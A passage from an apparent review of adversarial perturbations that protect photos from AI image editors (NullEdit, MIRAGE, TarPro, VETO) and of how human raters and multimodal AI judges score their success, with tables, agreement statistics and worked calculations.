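where Sim is an average cosine similarity. The first term moves the representation away from the requested edit, and the second draws it towards "change nothing". The program averages the gradient over eight sample instructions, so that one perturbation works for many requests. On four instructions that the optimisation had not used, NullEdit kept more than 90% of its effect.

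Both terms are necessary. The first alone prevented the edit but ruined the picture, and with the second alone the editor mostly carried out the edit. Their balance is also delicate. When Huang and colleagues set λ below 1, the instruction-following part of the EditReward score fell to about −1.6, lower than for the final method. This would look like better protection if judged by instruction following alone, but a face detector found no face in at least 93.5% of the outputs.

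The table gives their results on 50 celebrity portraits, with 12 instructions each and a perturbation budget of 16/255. DiffPGD protects images by disturbing the denoiser. Similarity means similarity to the original photo, so a high value is good for a no-op.

| Editor and protection | Instruction following (lower = less edited) | Face similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit, none | 0.592 | 0.455 | 0.748 |
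| Step1X-Edit, DiffPGD | −0.482 | 0.292 | 0.380 |
| Step1X-Edit, DeContext | −0.230 | 0.141 | 0.292 |
| Step1X-Edit, NullEdit | −1.218 | 0.550 | 0.780 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, none | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.733 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, DiffPGD | −0.035 | 0.433 | 0.547 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, DeContext | 0.552 | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, NullEdit | −0.897 | 0.543 | 0.576 |

The results on Step1X-Edit support the claim well. The protected outputs follow the instruction least, and they are closer to the original photo than ordinary edits are, as an unedited picture should be. On Qwen-Image-Edit the protected outputs also follow the instruction much less, but they are less like the original than ordinary edits by SSIM (0.576 against 0.733), and the face detector found no face in 7.5% of them. Many of these pictures must therefore contain changes that nobody asked for. Ten people compared the four protections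 and gave NullEdit the top score for similarity to a no-op in 73.5% of trials. This makes it the best of the four but doesn't show how many outputs were true no-ops.

NullEdit and FaceLock use the same kind of face-similarity measurement, but Huang and colleagues treat a high score as better for NullEdit, while Wang and colleagues treat a low score as better for FaceLock. If a protection made an editor return every photo untouched, the similarity would be close to 1, and FaceLock's criterion would rank that protection below no protection at all, which scored 0.833. Readers can interpret a face-similarity figure only if they know which outcome the protection was meant to produce.

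### A refusal instead of a picture

Nasery and colleagues designed MIRAGE to make image editors refuse the attacker's request. They count an edit as stopped when the service returns a message about its content policy instead of an image. By this measure, MIRAGE succeeded on more than 88% of photos with each of three commercial editors.

The perturbation makes an innocent photo resemble sexually explicit material to moderation software. Nasery and colleagues used five explicit images and three text descriptions as targets, and altered the photo so that its representations in several public models moved closer to those of the targets. Making the photo resemble violent imagery instead of sexual imagery caused fewer refusals from OpenAI's and Google's editors, but more from xAI's.

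For the owner, a refusal has the advantages of a no-op and also leaves no output to judge for likeness, realism or compliance. It doesn't depend on the instruction either, because the photo triggers it. Many of the tests used harmless requests such as "Put this person inside an office", which an editor would normally carry out. Using harmless requests matters when counting successes, because a service may refuse a request to undress someone whether or not the photo carries a perturbation.

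A refusal requires an editor with a filter, and an attacker can run an open editor without one, an objection that *VETO* also raises. The disguise might also cause a website that screens uploads with a similar model to block the photo when its owner tries to post it.

Counting only refusals can also understate how well a protection works. Nasery and colleagues simulated an attacker who used public models to push the protected photo back, away from the explicit material. Refusals fell to 12.5% on Google's and xAI's editors, but the clean-up also damaged the photos, and an AI judge concluded that the edited pictures showed a different person from the original. If identity loss counts as a success, the protection still did something for the owner.

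### Blocking some edits and allowing others

All the positions so far treat every edit as unwelcome. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes an owner who shares pictures for art, teaching or entertainment and wants people to be able to edit them. A protection can then fail by letting a malicious edit through or by spoiling an ordinary one.

They treat a malicious instruction as an ordinary one with something harmful added. If the attacker types "Make her naked and wear a hat", the ideal output shows the woman in her clothes and a hat. Write g for the editor, y_mal for the malicious instruction, y_nor for its ordinary part and M for the difference between two pictures. The perturbation minimises

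M( g(x + δ, y_mal), g(x, y_nor) ) + M( g(x + δ, y_nor), g(x, y_nor) )

The first term makes the malicious request produce the ordinary edit, and the second keeps ordinary requests working as before. In training, the second term has a tenth of the weight of the first.

This objective uses the clean edit as a reference, but more safely than protections that maximise the distance from it. A very small distance from a good edit suggests that the new picture is good too, while a large distance is only weak evidence that it is bad. The clean edit is therefore a better reference for what the owner wants to keep than for what she wants to destroy.

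To test malicious editing, Shen and colleagues edited pictures of synthetic people using 100 malicious instructions. They then used a safety classifier to measure the share of outputs containing sexual, violent or otherwise explicit content.

| Editor | No protection | PhotoGuard | MIST | EditShield | AdvDM | TarPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 49.34% | 33.62% | 42.96% | 49.35% | 39.03% | 9.85% |
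| MagicBrush | 51.39% | 48.00% | 48.48% | 24.47% | 26.97% | 9.49% |
| HQ-Edit | 47.40% | 85.32% | 51.45% | 23.71% | 34.31% | 11.07% |

TarPro has the lowest share on every editor. For ordinary edits on InstructPix2Pix, its results had an SSIM of 0.880 with the clean edits, compared with 0.381 for EditShield. TarPro's SSIM was only 0.630 on HQ-Edit, so ordinary users of that editor would notice a difference.

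The hard part of this position is separating malicious edits from ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues include deceptive content among the things an attacker might want, but a classifier for explicit images isn't designed to flag a man in handcuffs. *VETO* points out that a harmless instruction can become harmful when someone applies it to a particular person. If "malicious" means that the subject did not consent, the wording of the instruction can't determine whether an edit is malicious, and a protection that keeps ordinary edits working will also keep many malicious ones working.

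### Fakes that look fake

Under the ISR, a picture with severe artifacts counts as a success for the owner even if it shows exactly what the attacker asked for. Dong and colleagues reason that the damage defeats the attacker's purpose. *VETO* argues more specifically that such a picture is "no longer convincing as evidence" about the person or the scene.

That argument is strong for fakes meant to deceive. A forged photo of a politician taking a bribe works only if people believe it, and a smeared face and six-fingered hands will make many of them doubt it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2025 against the publication of intimate images without consent, makes a similar distinction. Its definition of a "digital forgery" covers an intimate image made or altered by software if, to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole, the image "is indistinguishable from an authentic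 visual depiction of the individual". A visibly garbled fake would seem to fall outside that definition, so a perturbation that spoils the picture could put it beyond the law's reach.

The argument is much weaker for humiliation. A girl may suffer from being recognisable in a sexual picture that her classmates pass round, even if they all know it is fake. *VETO* lists harassment and blackmail among the abuses that editors already enable, and harassment doesn't require anyone to be deceived. Neither Dong and colleagues nor *VETO* tested how an obviously fake picture affects the person in it, so the premise that a degraded picture is harmless rests only on reasoning about deception.

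The results of Shen and colleagues suggest that the problem is real. On HQ-Edit, PhotoGuard raised the share of explicit outputs from 47.40% to 85.32%. Its outputs were also very far from the ordinary edits used as references (SSIM 0.388), so by a distance measure, the protection would have looked strong. In Dong and colleagues' tests on the same editor, the ISR was at least 84% for all eight protections, including both versions of PhotoGuard. The two groups used different photos and instructions, but if both rates held for a single set of edits, at least 69% of them would be both "neutralised" and explicit.

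A classifier trained on ordinary pictures may misread distorted ones, and some of the 85% could show nothing recognizable. A person would have to look at the outputs and record whether explicit content is visible, regardless of who made the picture or how crude it is.

### Five outcomes under four criteria

The table applies four criteria to five outcomes. The first four outcomes are responses to "make her a witch", and the last is a response to a request to undress the woman. "Success" means the photo counts as protected under that criterion.

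| Outcome | Distance from the clean edit | ISR | Low face similarity | *VETO*'s four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean picture of a witch with another woman's face | Depends on the cutoff, since the rest may match | Probably no success: the witch is there and the picture is usable | Success | Success: wrong person |
| The unchanged photo | Success if the clean edit changed a lot, otherwise not | Success: no witch | No success: the face is intact | Success: no requested change |
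| A refusal | No score, because there is no picture | Success, if a missing picture counts as a mismatch | No score | Success, if a missing picture counts as a failed edit |
| An unrelated hallway | Success | Success: no witch | Success, or no score because there is no face | Success: no requested change |
| A garbled but explicit picture of her | Success | Success: degraded | Depends on whether her face survives | Success: major defects |

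Suppose a protection produces each outcome 20 times in 100 edits, and the garbled pictures still show her face. If refusals count as failed edits, the ISR is 80% and *VETO*'s tests give 100%. Face similarity gives 50% if a hallway counts as a lost identity, because 40 of the 80 pictures no longer show her. If the researcher leaves out pictures without a face, it gives 20 of 60, or 33%. The same protection can therefore score anywhere from 33% to 100%, and none of these scores separately counts the 20 garbled explicit pictures, which may hurt her most.

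Huang and colleagues propose the strictest criterion for the picture itself. Of the four outcomes that produce a picture, it accepts only the unchanged photo. It rejects the hallway image because that image doesn't preserve the source photo, even though it does the woman no harm.

### Which criterion fits which harm

A false accusation works if viewers recognise the person, see the invented event and believe the picture. Preventing any of these protects the subject, so *VETO*'s tests for the requested change, identity and major defects fit this harm. Its fourth test, for unrequested changes, does not fit, because a change elsewhere in the picture can leave the accusation just as convincing. For this harm, a researcher should drop that test or use the ISR with an added question about identity. A person should answer that question, because a recognition network can miss a likeness that viewers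 see.

A sexual image can do harm even if nobody believes it is real, so artifacts should count in the owner's favour only if they stop viewers from seeing the explicit content or recognising the person. The share of explicit outputs that Shen and colleagues report covers only explicitness, and recognisability would need a separate test. A high ISR is poor evidence of safety here, because the images counted as degraded may be just as humiliating.

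Some owners object to any use of their picture, harmful or not. An illustrator may not want a stranger to turn a drawing into an advertisement, even if it contains no face. The ISR suits this case because the stranger needs an edit that both follows the instruction and looks good enough to use. Owners who welcome ordinary edits need separate figures for malicious edits stopped and ordinary edits preserved, because a single average could hide that a protection does only one of the two.

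Most people who post a photo can't know which of these harms to expect. The safest outcomes for them are an unchanged photo, a refusal or an unrelated picture, since none of these shows them in a situation the attacker invented. An edit that loses their face is safe only if nothing else identifies them, and a ruined picture is safe only if people must believe a fake for it to do harm.

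## Who decides: human raters and AI judges

Whichever outcomes count as protection, a person or an AI model has to look at each picture and decide which outcome it shows. There are usually too many pictures for people to do this. Gu and colleagues tested ten protections on two editors with 3,000 pairs of photo and instruction, for a total of 60,000 protected edits. They used AI judges, as did Dong and colleagues, who designed the procedure.

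### The judging procedure

For the ISR, the verdict on a single edit comes about like this:

1. An AI judge receives the original photo, the protected edit and the instruction.
2. It answers yes or no to two questions: whether the edit fails to match the instruction, and whether the picture is badly degraded.
3. If either answer is yes, this judge's verdict is that the protection worked.
4. A second AI judge does the same, without access to the first judge's answers.
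5. The edit counts as neutralised only if both verdicts say so.

Write m and d for a judge's answers on mismatch and degradation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and A and B for the two judges. Over N edits,

ISR = (1/N) Σ max(m_A, d_A) · max(m_B, d_B)

Dong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gu and colleagues kept the rule but used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

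The rule for combining verdicts has a large effect on the result. When Dong and colleagues checked their two judge models, the models gave the same overall verdict on 74% of outputs and disagreed on the other 26%. Suppose a protection has an ISR of 60%, with the same rate of disagreement. Out of 100 edits, both models would judge 60 neutralised and 14 successful for the attacker, and they would split on 26. The reported rate would then be 73% on average with a single judge, and 86% if a "neutralised" verdict from either model were enough.

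### What the prompt leaves open

Gu and colleagues published the whole prompt for their judges, which is very short. The judge gets the instruction and two labeled pictures, and must decide whether the second fails to follow the instruction "compared to Image 1" and whether severe artifacts, noise or distortion make it unusable. The judge has to reply in a fixed format and is told, "Do not think or explain."

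Short answers are cheap to generate and easy for a program to read, but a verdict without a reason is hard to check. If Kimi K2.5 accepts a picture as a witch and Qwen3-VL rejects it, nobody can tell from the verdicts whether Qwen3-VL overlooked the hat or applied a stricter idea of what a witch looks like.

Neither question covers the person's identity. If the edited image shows a flawless witch with another woman's face, one judge could answer no to both questions, while another could answer yes to the first, because "make her a witch" refers to the woman in the original photo. If the two judges read the question differently, the rule counts the case against the protection. The prompt also doesn't cover half-completed edits or unrequested changes, whereas the judge's prompt in *VETO* covers all three cases.

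The prompt also describes the second picture as coming from a "protected/immunized version of the original image", which could bias the judge toward finding the edit spoiled. Gu and colleagues don't report whether the phrase affects the verdicts, though they could test this by judging the same pictures with and without it.

Whether a yes counts for or against the protection could also matter. For Gu and colleagues, a yes to either question favours the protection, while in *VETO* a yes means the attacker's edit succeeded. If a model tends to answer yes when it is unsure, protections would look better in the first study and worse in the second.

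### Comparing the judges with people

Dong and colleagues asked three people to judge 150 outputs sampled across protections, types of instruction and kinds of image. The people answered the same questions as the models. The table shows how often two raters gave the same answer.

| Raters compared | Mismatch | Degradation | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 84% | 79% | 76% |
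| Model and model | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Person and model | 73% | 72% | 74% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the ISR is a reliable substitute for human judgment, since people agreed with the models (74%) almost as often as with each other (76%). This is a fair argument for using a model in place of one person, but a weaker one for trusting the verdicts, because any two raters, human or not, disagreed on about a quarter of the outputs. The 74% also appears to be an average over pairs of one person and one model. If so, it doesn't show how often people agree with the combined verdict of both models, which is what the ISR counts.

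The two AI judges matched people about equally often on degradation (72%) and mismatch (73%), although they agreed with each other less about degradation (70%) than about mismatch (80%). This study therefore provides almost no evidence that AI judges are better at checking an instruction than at judging image quality, or that the mismatch verdicts are the more trustworthy half of the ISR.

Gu and colleagues report no comparison with people. The check by Dong and colleagues can't stand in for one, because it tested different models.

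*VETO* includes a much larger comparison of human and AI ratings. Ten student assistants, who had not worked on the method and did not know which protection they were looking at, rated 9,000 outputs as successful or failed edits, with one rating per output. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated the same outputs. On the editor FLUX.2, the human and AI success rates for photos protected with *VETO*'s own method differed by at most one percentage point. On FIBO-Edit, the students rated more edits as successful than the judge did for every protection. The table gives the Edit Success Rate on FIBO-Edit for the 150 requests that keep the original scene, with each protection at the budget the researchers selected for it.

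| Protection | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 35.3% | 59.3% |
| EditShield | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| DeContext | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| *VETO* | 5.3% | 12.7% |

The AI judge found that about one edit in ten got past EditShield, while human raters put it at almost four in ten. The judge was also stricter than people on unprotected photos, so it was generally stricter, not just wrong about protected ones. An owner who relied on its figures would overestimate how safe a photo was. The judge agreed with people more closely on rankings. Across all the benchmarks and both editors, they put the protections in the same order, except that PhotoGuard and EditShield swapped places in two of the comparisons on FLUX.2. However, the judge found no difference between DeContext and *VETO* in the table, while people saw a clear one.

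The judge's extra information may explain some of the gap. Besides the two pictures and the instruction, it received descriptions of the original scene and the intended result, which the human raters did not get. The description of the intended result partly serves as a reference, so a judge that took it literally may have rejected edits that people accepted. This can't explain everything, because on another benchmark, AnyEdit, the judge accepted 78.7% of FLUX.2's unprotected edits and people accepted only 67.3%.

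*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on references even more. Its benchmark tests edits that require reasoning, such as solving a puzzle in the picture. To score whether an edit follows the instruction, the AI judge is given a written description of the right answer or, where a description isn't enough, a picture of it. This works for a puzzle with one solution, but for "make her a witch", a reference picture would have all the same problems as the clean edit.

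### How far people agree with each other

Five people marked types of failure for *VETO*, all rating the same 300 outputs, which covered 30 requests, two editors and five conditions (no protection and four protections). On average, two raters agreed on 82.1% of the outputs. Agreement was 97.3% on the FLUX.2 edits that *VETO*'s perturbation had spoiled, but only 63.3% on FIBO-Edit's edits of unprotected photos. Ruined pictures are easier to judge than ordinary edits with small flaws, so average agreement depends heavily on how many ruined pictures the sample contains.

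The researchers then compared the answers of two AI judges with the majority answer of the five people. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with the majority on 87.0% of outputs. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model, agreed on 71.9% of the 285 outputs for which it gave a readable answer.

It would be wrong to conclude that Gemini did better than a person because 87.0% is more than 82.1%. A majority of five is steadier than any one of its members, so it is easier to agree with. A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose each output has a correct verdict, and each person finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

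q² + (1 − q)² = 0.821

which gives q ≈ 0.90. The majority of five such people is right about 99% of the time. One person would then match the correct verdict on about 90% of outputs, against roughly 87% for Gemini and 72% for Qwen. On this rough estimate, Gemini is slightly worse than one careful person and Qwen is a good deal worse.

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on how the questions are asked. *VETO* also put its four tests to the judges as separate questions, without the scene descriptions, and counted an edit as failed if any answer reported a problem. Gemini's agreement with people barely changed, at 88.7%, but Qwen's fell to 56.5%. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly reports a problem in 10% of its answers, independently each time, will wrongly fail 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of good edits over four questions and 19% over two. This is a concern for the ISR, which combines two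 answers in the same way. One of Gu and colleagues' judges also belongs to the Qwen3-VL family, but they put both questions in a single prompt, so their results may not suffer as much.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

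Dong and colleagues report only the raw percentages, so kappa has to be estimated. If we assume that people and models each call 70% of the protections successful, two raters answering at random in those proportions would both say "success" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both say "failure" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so p_e is 58%. The 74% agreement between people and models then gives κ = (0.74 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.38, and the 76% agreement between people gives about 0.43.

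The 70% is an assumption, because Dong and colleagues don't publish this share, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Assumed share of "success" verdicts | Agreement by chance | κ for 74% agreement | κ for 76% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Under any of these assumptions, agreement is well above zero but far from perfect. The raters share some idea of what a neutralised edit looks like, but a single rater's verdict on one picture is not very reliable.

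*VETO* reports a kappa of 0.60 for Gemini and 0.37 for Qwen, so Qwen's 71.9% includes a lot of chance agreement. The breakdown by protection also shows how kappa can mislead. For the FLUX.2 edits of photos protected with *VETO*, Gemini matched the majority on 29 of 30 outputs (96.7%), yet kappa was exactly 0. This happens when one side gives the same verdict on every picture, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. The 0 doesn't mean Gemini judged those outputs badly. Nearly all of them were failures, so they couldn't show whether it can recognise a success.

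AI judges can agree closely with human raters when the questions are concrete. In *INFOEDIT*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested edits of infographics and wrote separate yes-or-no criteria for each kind of request. For a request to swap two blocks of a diagram, for instance, both blocks had to change places with their content unchanged. That is much easier to judge than whether a smeared face makes a picture unusable. Their AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the majority of three experts on 92.0% to 98.1% of outputs, depending on the editor. One of the three editors almost never succeeded, which makes agreement easy, but agreement also stayed high when they looked at accepted and rejected edits separately.

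### Is a verdict from two judges a lower bound?

Dong and colleagues argue that requiring both models to agree makes the ISR a "robust lower bound" on how well a protection works, because one model's error can't produce a success by itself. The rule removes some errors, but it can still fail in two ways.

The models may make the same mistakes, as the two Gemini models in Dong and colleagues' comparison seem to have done when judging mismatch. They agreed with each other on 80% of outputs but with people on only 73%, while people agreed with each other on 84%. Under the same simple assumptions as before, these figures imply that a person judges mismatch correctly 91% of the time and a model 78%. The two models would agree on only about 66% of outputs if their errors were independent. The extra agreement probably comes from shared mistakes, which is unsurprising for two models from one developer.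 Gu and colleagues chose models from two companies, which should reduce the overlap, though they don't report how often those models agreed.

Independent errors can also push the ISR too high. Suppose each judge recognises 90% of neutralised edits but also mislabels 30% of the attacker's successful edits as neutralised. The table shows the resulting ISR.

| Edits truly neutralised | ISR if errors are independent | ISR if both judges make the same errors |
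|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.4% | 42% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 78% |

For the strong protection, the ISR is below the true rate in both columns, as Dong and colleagues intend. For the weak one it is above the true rate, even with independent errors, because the judges have so many successful edits to misjudge. The ISR also understates the gap between the two protections, giving 43 or 36 points instead of 60. So the two-judge rule gives a lower bound only when false alarms are rare or the protection is already good, and a researcher needs human verdicts to know whether either condition holds.

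### Details that sway a judge

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tests whether multimodal large language models (MLLMs) change their scores for reasons unrelated to the edit. Five of these AI judges scored 1,196 real edits from 1 to 10 on following the instruction, on quality and on preserving detail. They then scored the edits again with one of 13 changes that should make no difference, such as a small sticker on the picture, a brighter image or a false statement that most other evaluators liked the edit. People inspected samples of the altered pictures to confirm that the edit itself was no worse. To separate real effects from noise, the researchers also measured how much each judge's scores varied when nothing had changed.

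The false majority raised all three scores for all five judges, so the two-judge rule would not remove this error by adding a second model. Telling a judge that the photo was protected might also bias its scores, although Huang, Song and Chen did not test that phrase. A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture moved the scores more than changing the brightness or saturation of the whole image. Protective perturbations often leave faint textures or patches in the output, and if judges react to such marks more strongly than people do, they will call some usable edits degraded.

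In 33 of the 34 cases where a change significantly affected a judge's agreement with people, agreement got worse. The judges were also unstable when choosing the better of two edits. Swapping the order of the pictures reversed up to 60.9% of one model's choices, while repeating the same question reversed 10.5%. The ISR avoids this order effect because the judge looks at one edit at a time.

The results are worse for some models than for others. Kimi K2.5, one of Gu and colleagues' judges, was the least affected by irrelevant changes and agreed most with people. Its scores moved by only about 0.2 points when it rated the same edit twice, while those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the judge in *VETO*, moved by about 1.4 points on the ten-point scale. These shifts can't be converted into an error in the ISR or the Edit Success Rate, because those depend on yes-or-no verdicts. A one-point shift would flip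 a verdict only when the edit was already close to the judge's cutoff. Half-spoiled edits are the most likely to be that close, and weak protections produce many of them.

### The same protections in two papers

Dong et al. and Gu et al. both tested seven of the same protections on InstructPix2Pix, using the instruction each perturbation was computed for. They used the same definition of the ISR, the same two-judge rule and almost the same perturbation budget.

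| Protection | ISR, Dong and colleagues | ISR, Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SIFM | 83% | 91% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 75% | 83% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion version | 69% | 83% |
| SDS | 69% | 86% |
| Semantic Attack | 66% | 86% |
| MIST | 64% | 86% |
| EditShield | 48% | 77% |

Every figure is 8 to 29 points higher in the later paper, and the order changes too. PhotoGuard's encoder version was 11 points ahead of MIST in one study and 3 points behind it in the other. SIFM came first and EditShield last both times, so the top and bottom of the ranking seem fairly reliable, but claims that one of the middle five beats another are not.

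The results on Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that the judges alone don't explain the higher failure rates on the other editor. Each group used its own pair of judges for both editors, and on Stable Diffusion 3 their figures for the five protections both tested differ by only 1 to 10 points, with neither group consistently higher. If Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL were simply more likely to label an edit a failure, their rates should be higher on Stable Diffusion 3 too.

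The images are a more likely cause. Dong and colleagues took their 100 images and instructions from the collection built to train InstructPix2Pix, so those requests probably suited the editor. Gu and colleagues took 500 from a different collection, Pico-Banana. If the old editor often fails on those requests even without protection, every protection will get a higher ISR there. The earlier paper also used 100 optimisation steps to compute its perturbations, while the later one used 20.

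The judges may still account for part of the difference. Running both pairs of judges on the same outputs would show how much of MIST's 22-point gap comes from the judges, but neither group reports having done so.

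## From single verdicts to a success rate: baselines, repeated attempts, new instructions and other editors

MIST's two scores on InstructPix2Pix, 64% and 86%, would be easier to interpret if Dong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues had also reported an ISR for unprotected photos. This would have taken little extra work, since both groups had already edited the unprotected photos to calculate PSNR and LPIPS and only had to show those edits to the same judges.

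### Taking out the editor's own failures

Suppose an editor succeeds on 60% of a set of malicious requests when the photos are unprotected and on 21% when they carry a perturbation. If the judges make no mistakes, the ISR is 79%. But 40 of every 100 edits would have failed anyway, so the protection stopped 39 of the 60 that would have worked:

share of successes removed = 1 − p_protected / p_clean = 1 − 21/60 = 65%

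If a better editor succeeded on 95% of unprotected photos, the same ISR of 79% would mean that the protection removed 1 − 21/95 = 78% of the successful edits.

The attack success rate for classifiers makes a similar correction by counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand. For image editing, counting only photos whose clean edit succeeded can make a useless perturbation look protective. For example, if every photo has a 60% chance of a good edit with any seed, a useless perturbation changes the outcome only as a new seed would. Of the 60 photos in 100 with a good clean edit, 24 will now fail, which looks like a protection rate of 40%. But 24 of the other 40 will now succeed, so the attacker still gets 60 good edits. Dividing the overall success rate on protected photos by the rate on clean photos gives 1, which correctly indicates no effect.

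The results for FIBO-Edit in *VETO* show how much the baseline can matter. On unprotected photos, 48.7% of open-frame edits, which put the subject in a new scene, succeeded. With EditShield at a budget of 12/255, 46.7% succeeded, a difference of three edits out of 150. Without the baseline, the failure of more than half the edits on protected photos would look like moderately good protection.

*VETO* avoids this problem in part of its results by reporting a relative success rate, which is the success rate on protected photos divided by the rate on unprotected ones. A value of 0 means that no edit succeeds, and 1 means that the protection has no effect. In a test of 300 requests on FLUX.2, the relative rate was 3% for *VETO* and 36% for DeContext. The editor succeeded on 81% of the unprotected photos, so these rates correspond to about 2 and 29 successful edits per 100 requests. The researchers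 had strengthened the tested versions of both protections against image processing. DeContext had a budget of 32/255, and *VETO* had a budget of 8/255, one of three tried for it in this test.

The relative rate also helps the researchers choose a budget for each protection in their main comparison. For five budgets between 4/255 and 32/255, they calculate

D = √( LPIPS² + (ESR / ESR_base)² )

LPIPS is the distance between the protected photo and the original, and ESR_base is the Edit Success Rate on unprotected photos. A small D means the perturbation is hard to see and stops most edits. The researchers keep the budget with the smallest D for each method, which is fairer than giving every method the same budget, since perturbations of equal size can differ in visibility. For the 300 requests on FLUX.2, that was 4/255 for *VETO* and 32/255 for DeContext. However, they choose the budget on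 the same requests they use for the final results, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it is. When they repeated the choice for *VETO* on random halves of the requests, the FLUX.2 budget never changed, but the FIBO-Edit budget changed in 21 of 100 draws.

Papers should report the absolute success rate as well as the relative one. If an editor succeeds on 10% of unprotected photos and 5% of protected ones, the relative rate is 50%, which makes the protection look mediocre even though the owner's risk is small. Researchers need the relative rate to compare protections, and owners also need the absolute rate to judge their risk.

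Dividing by the baseline doesn't remove the judge's errors. For FIBO-Edit edits within the original scene, EditShield's relative success rate was 16% according to the AI judge and 44% according to people.

### Several tries at the same photo

The ISR is a share of editing attempts, not of photos, and an attacker who keeps trying new seeds needs only one good result.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

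1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an ISR of 79% means that each attempt has an independent 21% chance of producing a good edit, five attempts give the attacker a 69% chance of at least one. But the same ISR could also mean that the perturbation protects 79% of photos against every seed and does nothing for the other 21%, in which case more attempts don't help the attacker.

| Attempts per photo | Photos edited successfully, if all are equally at risk | Photos edited successfully, if 21% are never protected |
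|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% |
| 5 | 69% | 21% |
| 10 | 91% | 21% |

Real protections should fall between these columns. If photo i has its own success probability pᵢ, the share of photos that the attacker can edit in n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all photos. For a given average of pᵢ, this share is largest when all photos have the same probability and smallest when every probability is 0 or 1. Neither the ISR nor the Edit Success Rate measures how pᵢ varies across photos when each photo gets only one output per request.

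*VETO* tested this directly by running each of the 300 requests on FLUX.2 five times with different seeds, starting from the same protected photo each time, and counting a request as successful if any attempt worked. The last column of the table shows what the five-attempt rate would be if all requests were equally likely to succeed.

| Protection | One attempt | Five attempts | Five attempts, if all requests were equally at risk |
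|---|---|---|---|
| DeContext | 31.3% | 51.7% | 85% |
| *VETO* | 3.3% | 7.3% | 16% |

Both measured rates are well below those in the last column, so some combinations of photo and request are much better protected than others. Still, with DeContext, 17% of the 100 requests meant to damage someone's reputation succeeded at the first attempt and 33% succeeded within five. An owner who relied on the first figure would underestimate the risk from repeated attempts by about half.

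The test doesn't give a five-attempt rate for unprotected photos, so we can't calculate a relative rate. The researchers also repeated the same wording each time, whereas a frustrated attacker would probably rephrase the request. Every extra output gives the AI judge another chance to accept a failed edit by mistake. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed edits, independently each time, five attempts would produce at least one false success for almost 10% of requests, which is more than the 7.3% for *VETO*. That 7.3% is only 22 requests, so a person could check every output the judge accepted.

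Showing that one particular photo is safe takes many more seeds than estimating an average over hundreds of photos. If five attempts on a photo all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 0.45)⁵ is about 0.05. Twenty failures in a row lower that limit to 14%, and 59 lower it to 5%. For an average over hundreds of photos, five seeds per photo are enough to show how quickly the success rate climbs with repeated attempts.

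An owner could run such a test before posting a photo and increase the budget if an edit succeeds. *VETO* estimates how much this could help by choosing, for each photo, the smallest budget at which the edit failed. On FIBO-Edit, the success rate fell from 10.0% to 0.7%, and the photos were less distorted on average. But this choice relied on the attacker's actual instruction and seed, and at some of the chosen budgets the edit may have failed by chance. *VETO* presents the result as a sign of what is possible, not as a working method.

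### Instructions the owner did not expect

Testing a perturbation against the same instruction used to create it is too easy, since a photo's owner can't know in advance what instruction someone will use. Dong and colleagues wrote five new instructions for each of their 100 photos and left the perturbations unchanged. The ISR of their method, SIFM, fell from 79% to 65% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 97% to 71% on HQ-Edit.

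In the same tests, scores also fell for EditShield and PhotoGuard's encoder version, which don't use an instruction and so can't adapt to one. This casts doubt on the natural explanation that the perturbation's score fell because it had adapted too closely to one instruction.

| Protection | Uses an instruction | Stable Diffusion 3 | HQ-Edit | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFM | Yes | 79% → 65% | 97% → 71% | 83% → 68% |
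| PhotoGuard, encoder version | No | 63% → 54% | 84% → 62% | 75% → 51% |
| EditShield | No | 50% → 26% | 88% → 45% | 48% → 36% |

On every editor, SIFM lost more points than one of these protections and fewer than the other. The new instructions were probably easier for the editors to carry out, which would lower every ISR. SIFM's adaptation to the original instruction may therefore explain little or none of its loss. Measuring the ISR of unprotected photos under both sets of instructions would settle the question.

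When Gu and colleagues switched to new instructions, SPIN's ISR fell only from 90% to 85% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 94% to 91% on InstructPix2Pix, and it had the highest score on both. However, on Stable Diffusion 3 the score of PhotoGuard's encoder version rose from 58% to 67%, although its perturbation was the same, and MIST's score rose from 56% to 66%. With 500 photos, these increases are unlikely to be due to chance, so the new requests were probably harder for the editor, the opposite of what seems to have happened in the earlier paper. Part of SPIN's 85% may come from the same cause. SPIN's lead over the other methods is better evidence, since every method was tested on the same requests.

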